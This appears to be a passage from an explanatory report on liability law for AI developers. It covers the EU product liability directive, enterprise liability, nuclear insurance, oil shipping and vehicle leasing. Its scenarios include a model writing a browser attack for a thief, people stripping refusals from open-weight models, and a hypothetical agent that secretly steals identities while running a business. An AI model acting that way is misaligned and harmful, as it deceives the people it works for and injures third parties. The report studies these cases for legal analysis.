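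Product liability also grew out of consumer protection, so it can fit poorly when the victim is a stranger rather than a customer. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), victims of the Oklahoma City bombing sued the maker of the fertiliser used in the bomb. An appeals court dismissed the claim because the victims couldn't show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. The accounting firm would have a similar problem with GLM-5.3, since the model did what the thief asked. A developer might also have to choose between protecting strangers and serving customers before it publishes weights, because training a model not to help someone start a pandemic would make it less useful for legitimate biology.

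Carelessness can be hard to prove in a negligence case. Ramakrishnan would ease this by borrowing a rule from product liability, under which an obvious malfunction can itself be evidence of a defect. If a model did something that would be a crime or serious wrong for a person, or that plainly violated legitimate expectations of safety, a jury could find the developer careless without further proof. This would help people harmed by a hosted model more, because the developer of a downloaded model could argue that somebody had altered the copy.

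### Makers of component parts

A toy company that puts a language model into a talking bear is using the model as a component. Under Section 5 of the Restatement, the maker of a component is liable if the component itself is defective, or if the maker substantially participates in integrating it into the finished product and the integration makes the product defective.

A developer that hosts the model for a toy company's bear might help the company write the model's instructions and set its filters, and so take part in the design. A developer that published the weights may never have heard of the bear, and would be liable only if the weights were defective when it released them. Because taking part in the design can make a developer liable, the rule gives developers a reason to avoid involvement in products built on their models.

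In *Garcia*, the court considered whether Google was liable as the maker of a component part, according to the legal blog AI Laws. Google remained a defendant until the settlement.

Sharkey thinks component makers may have wider duties. In *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that a company that sold turbines can have a duty to warn about asbestos-containing parts that others added later. Sharkey compares the asbestos to child sexual abuse material used to fine-tune an image generator, and suggests that a developer who learns of this might have a duty to warn or to build safeguards.

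The comparison is imperfect. *DeVries* was a maritime case, and the Court limited the duty to products that require the dangerous part to work. An image generator works well without abusive training material. California's *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* also weighs against liability, since it protected makers of non-defective parts.

### The EU's new directive

EU legislation has settled most of the questions that American courts are still considering. The European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (Directive 2024/2853, 2024) replaces a directive from 1985. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product whether customers install it or use it through the cloud, and it treats AI developers as manufacturers.

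A manufacturer is liable for a defective product even if it was not at fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect. A company that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour causes harm. It has a defence if even the most advanced scientific knowledge could not have revealed the defect, although member states can restrict this defence for some products.

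The directive doesn't cover services as such, but it counts a digital service as a component if a product needs it for one of its functions and the service is under the manufacturer's control. A hosted model that gives a toy bear its voice would qualify. A hosted chatbot is covered without this rule, because the directive already treats cloud software as a product.

Developers of released weights might also argue that a weights file is only a list of numbers until someone runs it, and so falls under the directive's exclusion for information, which includes "the mere source code of software". This argument looks weak, because the directive covers software on the ground that running it can cause damage, and the weights largely determine what a model does when it runs. However, no court has ruled on the argument.

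### Control and updates

A manufacturer normally has a defence if the defect appeared after it put the product on the market. It loses that defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within its control. Control lasts as long as the manufacturer can supply updates, either itself or through someone else.

A host controls its model for as long as the service runs, so it is responsible for bad updates and for failing to fix dangerous flaws that researchers discover after launch. It can't excuse such a flaw by citing what scientists knew at launch.

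It is less clear when the developer of released weights loses control. The developer can't change existing copies, but it can publish a corrected version, which might count as an ability to supply updates. If so, it could be liable for failing to publish a correction, but it would not be liable for a user's failure to install one. An open-weight developer could therefore reduce its exposure by continuing to publish corrections, even though many users would ignore them.

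The right to compensation usually expires ten years after the product first goes on the market. For published weights, the ten years would probably run from publication, however long copies stay in use. For a hosted model, the ten-year period restarts whenever the developer substantially modifies it.

### Easier proof

The directive also makes claims easier to prove. Someone with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product didn't meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

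Under another rule, which suits AI particularly well, the claimant need only show that a defect or its effects are likely if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. The claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI system works internally. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

A claimant could obtain a hosted model's logs through disclosure, whereas the developer of a downloaded model may have only test results to disclose. A court can use the presumptions to link a defect to an injury, but not to identify which of several models was running.

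### When someone alters the weights

A person who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and puts it back on the market counts as its manufacturer. They can escape liability if they prove the damage came from a part they did not change. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, accordingly places product liability for modified models on their deployers, but observes that liability does little about misuse by people who aren't in business.

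Other product safety rules may define what counts as a substantial modification. If they don't, a modification is substantial only if it makes the product more hazardous and changes its performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment.

Under this second condition, a developer that releases weights could pass on liability more easily if its risk assessment was careless than if it was careful. Developers know that people will strip out a model's refusals, and a thorough risk assessment would mention this. Someone who removed them might then not count as a new manufacturer, because the developer had foreseen the change. The careful developer could still argue that the defect did not exist when it published the weights, but the claimant would reply that refusals so easy to remove were a defect from the start.

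### Free software and commercial activity

The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Uploading such software to a public repository doesn't by itself count as putting it on the market. The directive usually doesn't cover non-profit organisations either, unless they supply the software commercially.

Software does not qualify for the exclusion just because it is free. The directive covers products that companies supply free of charge in the course of business, and it treats software as commercial if users provide personal data in exchange for it, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security or compatibility. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, an Austrian consultant's guide for small businesses, tentatively concludes that a free tool on a company's website would not qualify for the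 exclusion. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers software security, also distinguishes commercial from non-commercial open-source software.

Most open-weight models may not meet the directive's description of open-source software, because their developers don't openly share all the code or restrict what users can do. This makes little difference to a genuinely non-commercial release, which is exempt from liability under the directive because the developer never put a product on the market in the course of business.

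| What the developer does | American product liability | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Sells hosted access | Probably covers defects in the app | Applies |
| Releases weights to win other business | Arguably applies | Probably applies |
| Releases weights with no commercial motive | Almost certainly doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
| Uses the model only in-house | Doesn't apply | May apply if the first use is commercial and in the EU |

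If a company charges for a hosted medical chatbot and the chatbot tells a patient in Lyon to take a dangerous dose, the patient can claim compensation under the directive for any resulting injury. A disclaimer in the terms of service won't protect the company, because contract terms can't limit its liability for the injury.

If the company gives the weights away and earns its money from cloud computing, it would probably still be liable for a defect in the original model, since the free release helps to sell something else. However, the directive doesn't directly address this business model, and a company whose releases are less closely tied to its revenue would have a better argument against liability. The patient may also struggle to collect damages if the developer is outside the EU. The directive lets claimants sue an importer or the manufacturer's EU representative, but there may be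 neither when a user downloads a file directly from a foreign website.

A French firm that builds the weights into a symptom-checking app is itself a manufacturer, liable for defects in both the model and its own code. If the model's developer released the weights commercially, the patient can claim the full amount from either company, and the firm may be able to recover what it pays from the developer. If the release was non-commercial, the patient can claim under the directive only from the firm, which cannot share the cost with the developer. A cautious firm would therefore prefer a commercial supplier, ideally one that promises to cover its losses, so a non-commercial release would attract fewer business users.

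The EU rules on in-house use differ from the American ones because someone who makes a product for their own use can count as a manufacturer. The directive applies if the product's first use is in the EU and in the course of business, even if nobody else receives it. If the message-board sales agent ran in Paris, the injured brother might have a claim under the directive. It is doubtful whether a safety test counts as commercial use. A model that a developer uses only in California would probably be outside the directive.

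### What the directive leaves out

The accounting firm could not claim under the directive, which compensates only natural persons (human beings, not companies) and doesn't cover purely financial loss or data used for work. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a business selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for injuries to people, but not for money the agent loses.

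If the thief deleted a private victim's family photos, the victim could claim for the lost data but would have to show that GLM-5.3 was defective. The directive takes some foreseeable misuse into account, such as misuse by a distracted machine operator or a child, but a court might not extend this to a criminal whose model did as he asked. If the flaw in the browser was a defect, the directive would not reduce the browser maker's liability merely because a criminal had exploited it.

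For claims outside the directive, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault and causation easier to prove in claims involving AI. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law, so the accounting firm would have to rely on each country's existing rules on fault and burden of proof.

Some members of the European Parliament want to bring the proposal back. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialists and Greens called for new liability rules in an October debate, and that one Green member wanted them to cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the EU's AI Act already provides a full set of rules. But the Act mainly sets out what companies must do before any harm occurs, and it doesn't give an injured person a general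 right to damages.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the product liability directive into national law. Germany published its new law on 27 October. Austria's justice ministry had only a draft, and Januschewsky found no government bill before parliament on 4 December. If a country is late, claimants can't rely on the directive itself against a private company, although courts must interpret existing national law consistently with it as far as possible.

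The new rules don't cover products that went on the market before that date. Z.ai and Moonshot had already published the weights of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, so those releases probably stay under the older law, which left it unclear whether software counts as a product. The new rules apply to a hosted model once its developer substantially modifies it, and to a published model if someone substantially modifies it and puts it back on the market.

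### Should a free release get special treatment?

Choi thinks that liability shouldn't depend on how open a model is, and that a developer that gives one away owes the same reasonable care as a charity that runs a free clinic. Choi therefore thinks the debate about open-source AI has focused on the wrong question. Critics argue that companies misuse the "open source" label, as if a model that deserved the label would be immune from liability.

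Choi has drawn few direct replies, but the EU directive treats free software differently to avoid discouraging research and innovation. Another reason to do so is that a volunteer has no customers over whom to spread the cost of a claim, so one of the main justifications for strict liability is missing. Gomes also emphasises that released weights benefit the many countries that lack the computing power to train advanced models, because they can adapt a model locally instead of sending their data to a foreign host.

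These are good reasons to spare volunteers from strict liability, but they don't justify excusing a developer's carelessness. Choi's argument concerns due care, so it is compatible with the EU exclusion, which doesn't affect fault-based claims under national law. The reasons are also weaker for a large company than for a hobbyist. Alibaba, for example, can spread the cost of claims across its cloud customers and can afford to test a model before publishing it.

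## Enterprise liability and harms larger than the developer's assets

Alibaba's ability to spread claims across its cloud customers is one reason to favour enterprise liability, the principle that makes a pizza company pay for its couriers' collisions. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunk sailor returning to his Coast Guard ship in a floating drydock turned some wheels on the dock wall that opened valves. Water came in, and the ship slid off its blocks. Although the sailor had no orders to touch the wheels and the Coast Guard gained nothing from it, a federal appeals court made the government pay for the damage to the dock. The court reasoned that sailors on leave often come back drunk, and that some damage of this kind is a normal risk of running a ship.

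The court didn't need to find the Coast Guard careless. A shipping business can't predict which sailor will do something foolish, but it can estimate how often sailors will and buy insurance. It also keeps the profits, so it seems fair for it to pay for the accidents that shipping usually causes.

### Which business is the enterprise?

One company may train an AI model, another may host it, and thousands may adapt it. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants AI developers to be financially responsible for the safety of their products. But it is unsettled how much developers or the businesses that deploy their models would have to pay.

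Enterprise liability is easier to apply when the businesses involved have a common owner. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989, the US government argued that Exxon's drilling, refining, shipping and retail sales were all one enterprise, so the parent company should be liable for its shipping subsidiary. A developer that trains a model, hosts it and sells its own app is in a similar position. But Z.ai and a stranger who removes the refusals from GLM-5.3 have no common owner and share no revenue.

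A court could instead assign a loss to the activity it is characteristic of. Wrong doses are a normal risk of running a medical app, so the app's maker would pay for them. Attacks by altered copies are a normal risk of publishing a model that can write attacks, so the model's developer would pay for those. Many cases would fall between these two, such as a coding app that deletes a customer's records.

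The choice matters less for a hosted service, because the developer and the deployer have a contract and can adjust the price:

| Who pays the victim | Hosted service | Released weights |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | It can charge risky customers more or turn them away | It can't choose or charge downloaders, so it may withhold the weights |
| Deployer | It can demand a lower price or a promise of reimbursement | It usually bears the whole loss, and the developer has less reason to make the model safer |
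| Both | The victim collects from whichever can pay, and the contract divides the cost | The developer may pay for a deployer it can't find |

Holding both the developer and the deployer liable protects victims best, but it may discourage developers from helping deployers. In a 1972 case against Standard Oil, a court treated safety manuals that the company had given an independent contractor as evidence that it controlled the contractor's training. A developer that feared the same result might publish weights without safety advice.

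Another option is to make the developer pay only when nobody else is at fault. Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill that does this. If a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable business and the agent secretly steals people's identities, the developer pays unless the user or someone who modified the system intended the theft or could have foreseen it. The bill would not help the accounting firm, because the thief intended the harm.

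### Channelling in nuclear power

A legislature can decide in advance who is liable by channelling, which means directing all claims for a kind of harm to one party. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 does this for American nuclear power. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains that reactor owners must assume all liability for nuclear damage to the public and, after a severe release of radiation, give up most of their legal defences.

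Each reactor site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. In a $10 billion accident, the damaged site's insurer would pay the first $500 million and the owners would contribute $100 million per reactor. The law limits these contributions to $24.7 million a year per reactor, so full payment would take more than four years.

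The two layers provide about $15.5 billion, and a 5% surcharge can raise the total to $16.3 billion. The industry's liability is capped at that amount, and Congress decides whether to pay more. Ordinary property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, so the scheme is the main source of compensation.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* describes how quickly insurers paid after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. They advanced living expenses to evacuated families, some of whom later returned what they had not spent. The insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. No accident has yet drawn on the shared layer of coverage, so nobody knows how well it would work.

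Critics call the cap a subsidy. The average insurance premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public, but liability for a similar American accident involving three reactors would be capped at $47.8 billion.

A liability cap affects incentives in the same way as limited assets. With its liability capped at 500, the invented developer would make the same choice between hosting and release as a developer that owned only 500. Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that a cap doesn't limit the harm itself, but they suggest offering one as a reward to AI companies that join a program in which a federal body certifies their safety practices.

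### What released weights would need

The Price-Anderson Act works because the government knows who runs every reactor. Each reactor needs a licence and stays in one place, so its owner can be found and billed after an accident at someone else's plant. The developer of a hosted model could be billed in the same way, but people who run downloaded copies could not, because nobody has a list of them.

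A scheme for released weights would therefore have to channel claims to the developer, because the developer is the last party that everyone can identify. It would have to collect the money, or proof of insurance, before publication, because a regulator can't shut down the copies afterwards. It would also have to cover foreign developers, perhaps by requiring download sites and cloud companies to check that a model was covered before offering it.

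If every developer of a model capable of the Firefox attack paid into a shared fund, the fund could compensate the accounting firm without proof of which model the thief had used, which courts can't do. The firm would only have to show that an AI model probably wrote the attack, although even that may be difficult.

The nuclear scheme charges every large reactor the same amount after an accident. If AI developers contributed equally to a similar scheme, those that host their models would subsidise the greater risk of those that release weights. Charging more for release would correct this, but someone would have to estimate the extra risk. There are also far fewer leading AI developers than reactors, so each would have to promise much more to raise the same sum.

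### Limited assets under every rule

Without such a fund, a victim can't collect more than the defendant and its insurers have, whichever liability rule applies. Ramakrishnan gives an example of a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. It can choose among three safety programmes. The last two columns follow from these figures:

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Developer's expected payment | Expected harm |
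|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $50 million | $2 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $1 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $200 million |

The comprehensive programme is easily the best for society. But under strict liability the developer chooses the basic one, because it costs the developer $60 million in total, compared with $75 million for the advanced programme and $205 million for the comprehensive one.

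Like Shavell, Ramakrishnan thinks negligence gives the developer a better incentive than strict liability does. He adds that it gives the company's lawyers a reason to recommend good safety practices as protection against bankruptcy. This holds if courts require the advanced programme, because $50 million with no liability is cheaper than $60 million. If courts require the comprehensive programme, the developer is better off staying careless and risking bankruptcy, unless its assets exceed about $30 billion. Under strict liability, that threshold is $37.5 billion, so negligence helps only somewhat.

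Ramakrishnan's argument is stronger if a developer's chance of winning in court rises gradually with each safety improvement. Even then, a developer with few assets has little to lose by spending nothing on safety.

### Small companies in hazardous industries

A company can also respond to liability by moving dangerous work into a firm with few assets. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied hazards such as industrial carcinogens, which may make a worker ill decades after exposure. By then, a small company may have paid its profits to its owners and closed.

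They used a regression to explain the entry of small firms into the US economy between 1967 and 1980, when liability for such diseases expanded, and estimated that the incentive to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations by roughly 20%. Barney, Edwards and Ringleb similarly found in *Organizational Responses To Legal Liability* that companies facing claims over hazardous materials were more likely to split up their production, and that small firms' production increased.

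The 20% figure is open to doubt. *Taxation, Fines, and Producer Liability Rules* (Hamilton 1998) shows that small firms can enter after liability increases even if every firm can pay damages in full. In one version of the model, an accident at a firm with output y causes damage of b + βy², and the most profitable output is √(b/β). If β quadruples, each firm halves its output, which can leave room for new competitors. An increase in small firms doesn't prove that large ones were trying to avoid lawsuits.

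Other evidence is mixed. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Austin and Alberini, 2001) compared American states that made polluters strictly liable at different times. It found that strict liability reduced the number and severity of toxic releases. Small firms may have specialised in riskier processes, but their number didn't necessarily grow. *Growing Out of Trouble?* found that companies facing claims over newly identified carcinogens tended to buy large, unrelated businesses, becoming bigger rather than smaller. Financially weak companies were especially likely to do so.

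### Oil shipping after the Exxon Valdez

After the Exxon Valdez spill, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which raised federal liability limits for tanker owners and let states impose unlimited liability. Many people predicted the big oil companies would hand their shipping to small operators with old ships and few assets to lose.

Brooks (2002), in *Liability and Organizational Choice*, found the opposite. He used Army Corps of Engineers records to measure how much American crude oil moved between domestic ports on ships operated by about 20 major oil companies. Their share was 28.8% in 1989, 62.2% in 1990 and around 67% from 1992. The amount they carried rose from 52 million tons in 1989 to 110 million in 1990.

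Brooks used the United Kingdom, where the law had not changed much, for comparison. The majors' domestic tanker shipments rose by 12% there in 1990 and fell back the next year, while they rose by 114% in the United States. He also found no sign that independent operators had left the American market or become unaffordable.

His explanation is that a careless contractor can be expensive. In his model, an activity earns 100 unless there is an accident, in which case it earns nothing and causes damage of 1,000. Spending 10 on safety makes the chance of an accident 1%, while spending 2 makes it 2%. A large company that does the work itself spends 10 and expects to earn 79. If it hires a contractor with only 500 in assets, the contractor spends 2 and the two firms together expect to earn 86, because the victims bear about half the damage. The company therefore uses the contractor.

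If a court might make the company pay what the contractor can't, the joint profit falls to 86 − 10q, where q is the chance of that happening. The company then does the work itself if q is above 70%. If the damage doubles to 2,000, that threshold drops to about 57%. Larger potential losses therefore encourage companies to keep control only if they are likely to have to pay for their contractors' accidents.

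Oil companies had reason to expect this. Florida, for example, made the owner of the oil pay any clean-up costs that the ship's owner left unpaid, unless the ship's owner met the state's insurance requirements. One entrepreneur offered, for a fee of 10 cents a barrel, to buy refiners' oil and own it during the voyage, but a New York court later held that liability under New York law did not depend on who owned the oil.

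The timing of the increase is strange, though. The Act became law only in August 1990, and the majors' share of the tanker fleet hardly changed until 1992. Brooks attributes the delay to the cost of buying and selling ships, but a change in how the records identified operators could also explain part of the jump. He also can't separate the effect of larger damages from the effect of liability for contractors. Many oil companies moved their shipping into separate subsidiaries to try to protect the parent's assets while keeping control of the ships.

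### Small developers and shell companies

A hosted model resembles oil shipping more than released weights do. An oil spill is sudden and easy to trace to the ship's owner, while harm from released weights, as with the carcinogens, may come years later and be hard to trace. If the law also held only deployers liable, q would be zero for the developer, and in Brooks's model nothing would deter the developer from leaving the risk to firms that can't pay.

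A rule like Florida's would give AI developers a reason to host their models. If a deployer didn't have enough insurance, the developer would have to pay the damages the deployer couldn't. A developer that hosts its model could ask for proof of insurance before opening an account, but one that publishes the weights can't check whether the people using them are insured.

A large developer could also set up a small company to publish its weights. This would give it only limited protection, because a claimant could still sue the parent for its own carelessness in training or testing the model. A start-up with few assets, or an individual who fine-tunes a model at home, would be better protected because they may be unable to pay even a modest claim. Some of these developers publish the altered copies that criminals use.

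### Developers abroad

A foreign developer may be outside the jurisdiction of American courts, even if it is rich. If the accounting firm sues Z.ai in an American court, it must first show that the court has jurisdiction over the company. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that a New Jersey worker couldn't sue a British manufacturer in New Jersey after its machine injured his hand, because the company had not directed its business at the state. A foreign developer that sells accounts to Americans is therefore easier to sue in the United States than one that posts its weights for anyone to download.

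Even a claimant who wins in an American court may be unable to collect. No treaty requires China to enforce American judgments. Chinese courts have enforced some, but a claimant can't count on it. If Z.ai has money in the United States, such as payments due from American customers, the claimant can try to seize that. A foreign host may also pay the judgment to protect its American business. A foreign developer that only publishes weights may have no American assets or business.

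Strict rules could therefore discourage American developers from releasing weights while having almost no effect on Chinese releases. American businesses would still use the Chinese models, and people harmed by those models would have to sue the businesses instead of the developers.

### Insurance

Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary policies. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley had already drafted a broader exclusion for some professional and management policies. Insurers particularly fear that a fault in one popular model could cause losses at thousands of businesses at once.

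Others sell policies specifically for AI. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla launched cover from underwriters at Lloyd's of London for businesses whose AI tools make mistakes or perform worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and audits. These products mostly suit businesses that use AI, and they don't offer a developer anywhere near $200 billion of cover.

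The exclusions may not last. After the 1990 oil law, the shipowners' mutual insurers that covered about 97% of tanker owners threatened to stop insuring voyages to the United States. In 1991 they settled for a small surcharge on those voyages.

Insurers rarely publish their prices, so there is little evidence on whether they charge differently for hosted and released models. They have good reasons to prefer hosting, because a host can show them its logs and stop a dangerous use quickly. A developer that has published weights can do neither, and may need insurance for as long as copies circulate.

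But premiums depend on the claims an insurer expects to pay. With the hypothetical developer's tracing rates of 90% for hosting and 20% for release, fair premiums under strict liability would be 18 for hosting and only 12 for release, so insurance would make release look safer than it is.

Weil wants developers to carry insurance in proportion to how dangerous their models' capabilities are. Companies might get around such a requirement, as shipowners did in the oil industry. When new proof-of-insurance rules were about to apply at the end of 1994, shipowners found that they could stay under the old, weaker rules for three more years by changing a ship's operator. Applications rose from about 124 in a normal month to 615 in December.

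Insurers may also dispute claims. Exxon and its insurers went to court over the $2 billion Exxon had spent after the Valdez spill, because the insurers said the company had done more cleanup than the law required. And no insurer could cover a catastrophe that bankrupted the insurance industry.

### Punitive damages for uninsurable risk

In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Weil proposes making developers pay for uninsurable risks before a catastrophe happens. If a model causes a smaller accident that could have been much worse, the court would add punitive damages based on the risk of the larger one. The award would be highest where preventing the smaller accident would also have made the catastrophe less likely.

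The hypothetical developer has assets of 500. Each year its model has a 1% chance of causing a loss, which would be 2,000 if the model is hosted and 6,000 if the weights are released. The part of the loss that the developer couldn't pay averages 15 a year for hosting and 55 for release. If the model also causes one small related accident a year, courts could add that amount to the damages for the accident. Not counting compensation for the small accidents, hosting would then be worth 60 to the developer and release 30, the same as if it could pay for the full loss.

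This works only if victims can trace the small accidents. With 90% of accidents traced under hosting and 20% under release, the expected punitive damages would be 13.5 for hosting and 11 for release. Hosting would then be worth 61.5 and release 74, so the developer would release the weights. A court could correct for this by awarding 275 for each traced accident from released weights. But if the small accidents happened only once in 20 years, the award would have to be even larger, and the developer couldn't pay it.

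American law would have to change as well. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malice or reckless indifference, and Weil would allow them without either. The Supreme Court also said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. In the Exxon Valdez case, a jury awarded fishermen $287 million in compensation and $5 billion in punitive damages, but the Supreme Court eventually cut the punitive award to about $507 million.

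The hardest problem is estimating the risk of something that has never happened. If one expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and another at 0.01%, the proper awards differ by a factor of 100, and a jury has little basis for choosing between them. Developers would have another reason not to study catastrophic risks, since their own estimates could determine what they pay.

Punitive damages are also hard to combine with compulsory insurance. California and some other states don't allow insurers to cover them, because the punishment is meant to fall on the wrongdoer. A developer there would have to pay the award from its own assets, so the proposal would have the least effect on developers with few assets.

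## Vehicles: leasing, private ownership and robotaxis

In 1924, New York made car owners liable for the negligence of anyone who drove their cars with permission. The appeals judge Carni (2008) wrote in *Graham v Dunkley* that the aim was to give injured people someone to sue who could afford to pay. New York courts later treated leasing companies as owners because they held the title, even though someone who leases a car for three years keeps it at home and decides where to drive it. If the driver carelessly injured a pedestrian, the pedestrian could sue the leasing company for the whole loss, even if the company had done nothing wrong.

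A company that instead lent the driver money to buy the car faced no such claim, because the driver held the title. Leasing companies could therefore avoid liability by giving up ownership, much as an AI developer might avoid some liability by giving up control of a model.

### Leasing companies leave New York

General Motors' finance company stopped leasing in New York in April 2003, Ford's stopped three months later, and Chrysler's stopped in May 2004, according to F&I and Showroom's *Vicarious Liability Out, Big 3 In* (2005). Honda's finance company, Chase and several smaller lenders also stopped, according to Koevary's *Automobile leasing and the vicarious liability of lessors*. The General Motors, Ford and Honda companies had accounted for 75% of the state's car leases. Ford's company left even though leasing made up about a quarter of Ford's New York car sales, as Insurance Journal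 (2003) reported.

Lessors had seen how large a single claim could be. In a Rhode Island case that WardsAuto described, a driver with a JP Morgan lease rear-ended another car and killed the parents of a baby. The driver's insurance paid $1.3 million, and a jury awarded $28 million against the bank. The bank's insurer paid the award, and the bank stopped leasing.

Some companies stayed in New York and raised their fees by several hundred dollars. Others replaced leases with balloon loans, in which the customer made monthly payments for a set term, then either paid a large final sum to keep the car or handed it back. These loans worked much like leases, except that the customer held the title during the term. The finance company was therefore not liable for crashes, which left victims with one fewer defendant to sue even though the cars and drivers were the same.

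Customers with balloon loans paid interest and sales tax on the whole value of the car, whereas a lease charged them only for the part they used. Koevary says the finance companies didn't consider the loans competitive and expected customers to take ordinary car loans instead. A company would switch from leases to balloon loans only if it expected liability to cost more than the business it lost.

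### Prices and volumes

Most of the figures on the law's effects came from people who wanted to repeal it. Claims Journal (2004) published estimates by carmakers and dealers, and The Auto Channel's *Vicarious Liability Threatens New York Leasing* (2003) reported a survey by lessors. The New York State Assembly's *McDonough* gives one legislator's list of the companies that left.

| Claim | Reason for caution |
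|---|---|
| Leasing fell by 36% in New York in 2003 and by 18% elsewhere (Claims Journal) | Other local causes may explain part of the difference |
| Leasing in New York fell by 75% (F&I and Showroom) | This may confuse the fall with the 75% share of leases that three departing lenders had held |
| Customers paid an extra $525 per lease in fees (Claims Journal) | Some of this money may have compensated crash victims |
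| Buyers who would have leased paid an extra $707 in sales tax (Claims Journal) | The state received this money, and some of them might have bought anyway |
| Lessors faced 2,564 claims for $6.67 billion from 2000 to mid-2003 (The Auto Channel) | Claimants demanded this much, but lessors paid less |
| Nearly 20 carmakers left or cut back (New York State Assembly) | The list counts Buick, Cadillac and Chevrolet separately from General Motors |

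The often-repeated $1 billion cost is uncertain. Koevary reports lessors' claim that they had lost this much since 1997, while WardsAuto says rental and leasing companies paid it in 1997 alone.

The gap of 18 percentage points in 2003 is probably the best estimate of the effect on volume, because it allows for the national decline in leasing. It may understate the effect over a full year, since General Motors left in April and Ford in July. Judge Carni took his account of the companies' response from briefs filed by interested parties, and the federal appeals judge Kravitch (2008), in *Garcia v. Vanguard Car Rental USA, Inc*, admitted that the court did not know "with any certainty" who bore the costs or what effect they had.

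### The Graves Amendment

On 10 August 2005, a federal law known as the Graves Amendment stopped states from holding rental and leasing companies liable merely because they own a vehicle. A company is still liable for its own negligence, such as renting a car to someone visibly drunk, and states can require it to carry insurance.

General Motors, Ford and DaimlerChrysler announced that they would return to leasing in New York once the president signed the law. General Motors and Chrysler planned to start immediately, and Ford in September. These decisions are better evidence of the rule's effect than any of the industry's estimates, because several large companies had given up a profitable business at different times, blamed the same rule, and all decided to return when it ended.

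Short-term rental companies behaved differently. Auto Rental News reports that Jerrold Nadler, a New York congressman who opposed the amendment, called New York one of the country's most active car rental markets despite its unlimited liability. A leasing company could transfer the title to its customer, but a company that rents out a car for a weekend can't sensibly sell it to each driver, so it has to accept the liability or leave the market. Liability is therefore most likely to change a business's legal form when another form can serve the same customers at a modest extra cost. AI developers are closer to the leasing companies, since many customers can use either a hosted model or a downloaded one.

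A witness told the Senate Commerce Committee that owner liability had encouraged rental companies to be careful about whom they rented to. Florida had designed its rule partly to encourage such care. From 1999, it capped a rental company's liability at $100,000 per injured person and $300,000 per crash, but made the company liable for up to $500,000 more in economic losses if the driver had less than $500,000 of insurance. A company could reduce its exposure by checking the customer's policy. The Graves Amendment overrode this rule too, despite the cap, because Congress distinguished a company's own negligence from its customer's.

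In April 2026, New York's highest court confirmed that little of the old liability survives. The amendment covers trucks rented by businesses, such as film crews or shops, just as it covers cars rented by families. In *Second Child v Edge Auto, Inc*, an employee had sideswiped another vehicle in a truck that his employer had rented. Singas (2026), writing for the majority, held that New York can require rental companies to carry insurance but can't make them provide the first layer of cover for a customer's carelessness. The court refused to reconsider in June, according to CCJ's *NY truck rental decision bolsters rental agencies vs. liability claims*.

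### *Benavides v. Tesla*

Tesla can monitor how its customers drive, which a leasing company could not do in 2003. A jury has ordered Tesla to pay damages after a crash in which the driver admitted he was not looking at the road.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. McGee pressed the accelerator, overriding Autopilot's limit of 45 miles per hour, and reached 62. He then dropped his phone and reached for it. The car went through a T-junction and hit a parked SUV, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died and Dillon Angulo was badly hurt. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that earlier cases had not involved a victim outside the Tesla.

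According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving in the three months he had owned the car. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and continuing with Autopilot on. Tesla recorded the misuse but did not significantly restrict his access. It also let drivers use Autopilot on rural two-lane roads like this one, although the owner's manual said Autosteer, the steering feature, was only for highways and limited-access roads.

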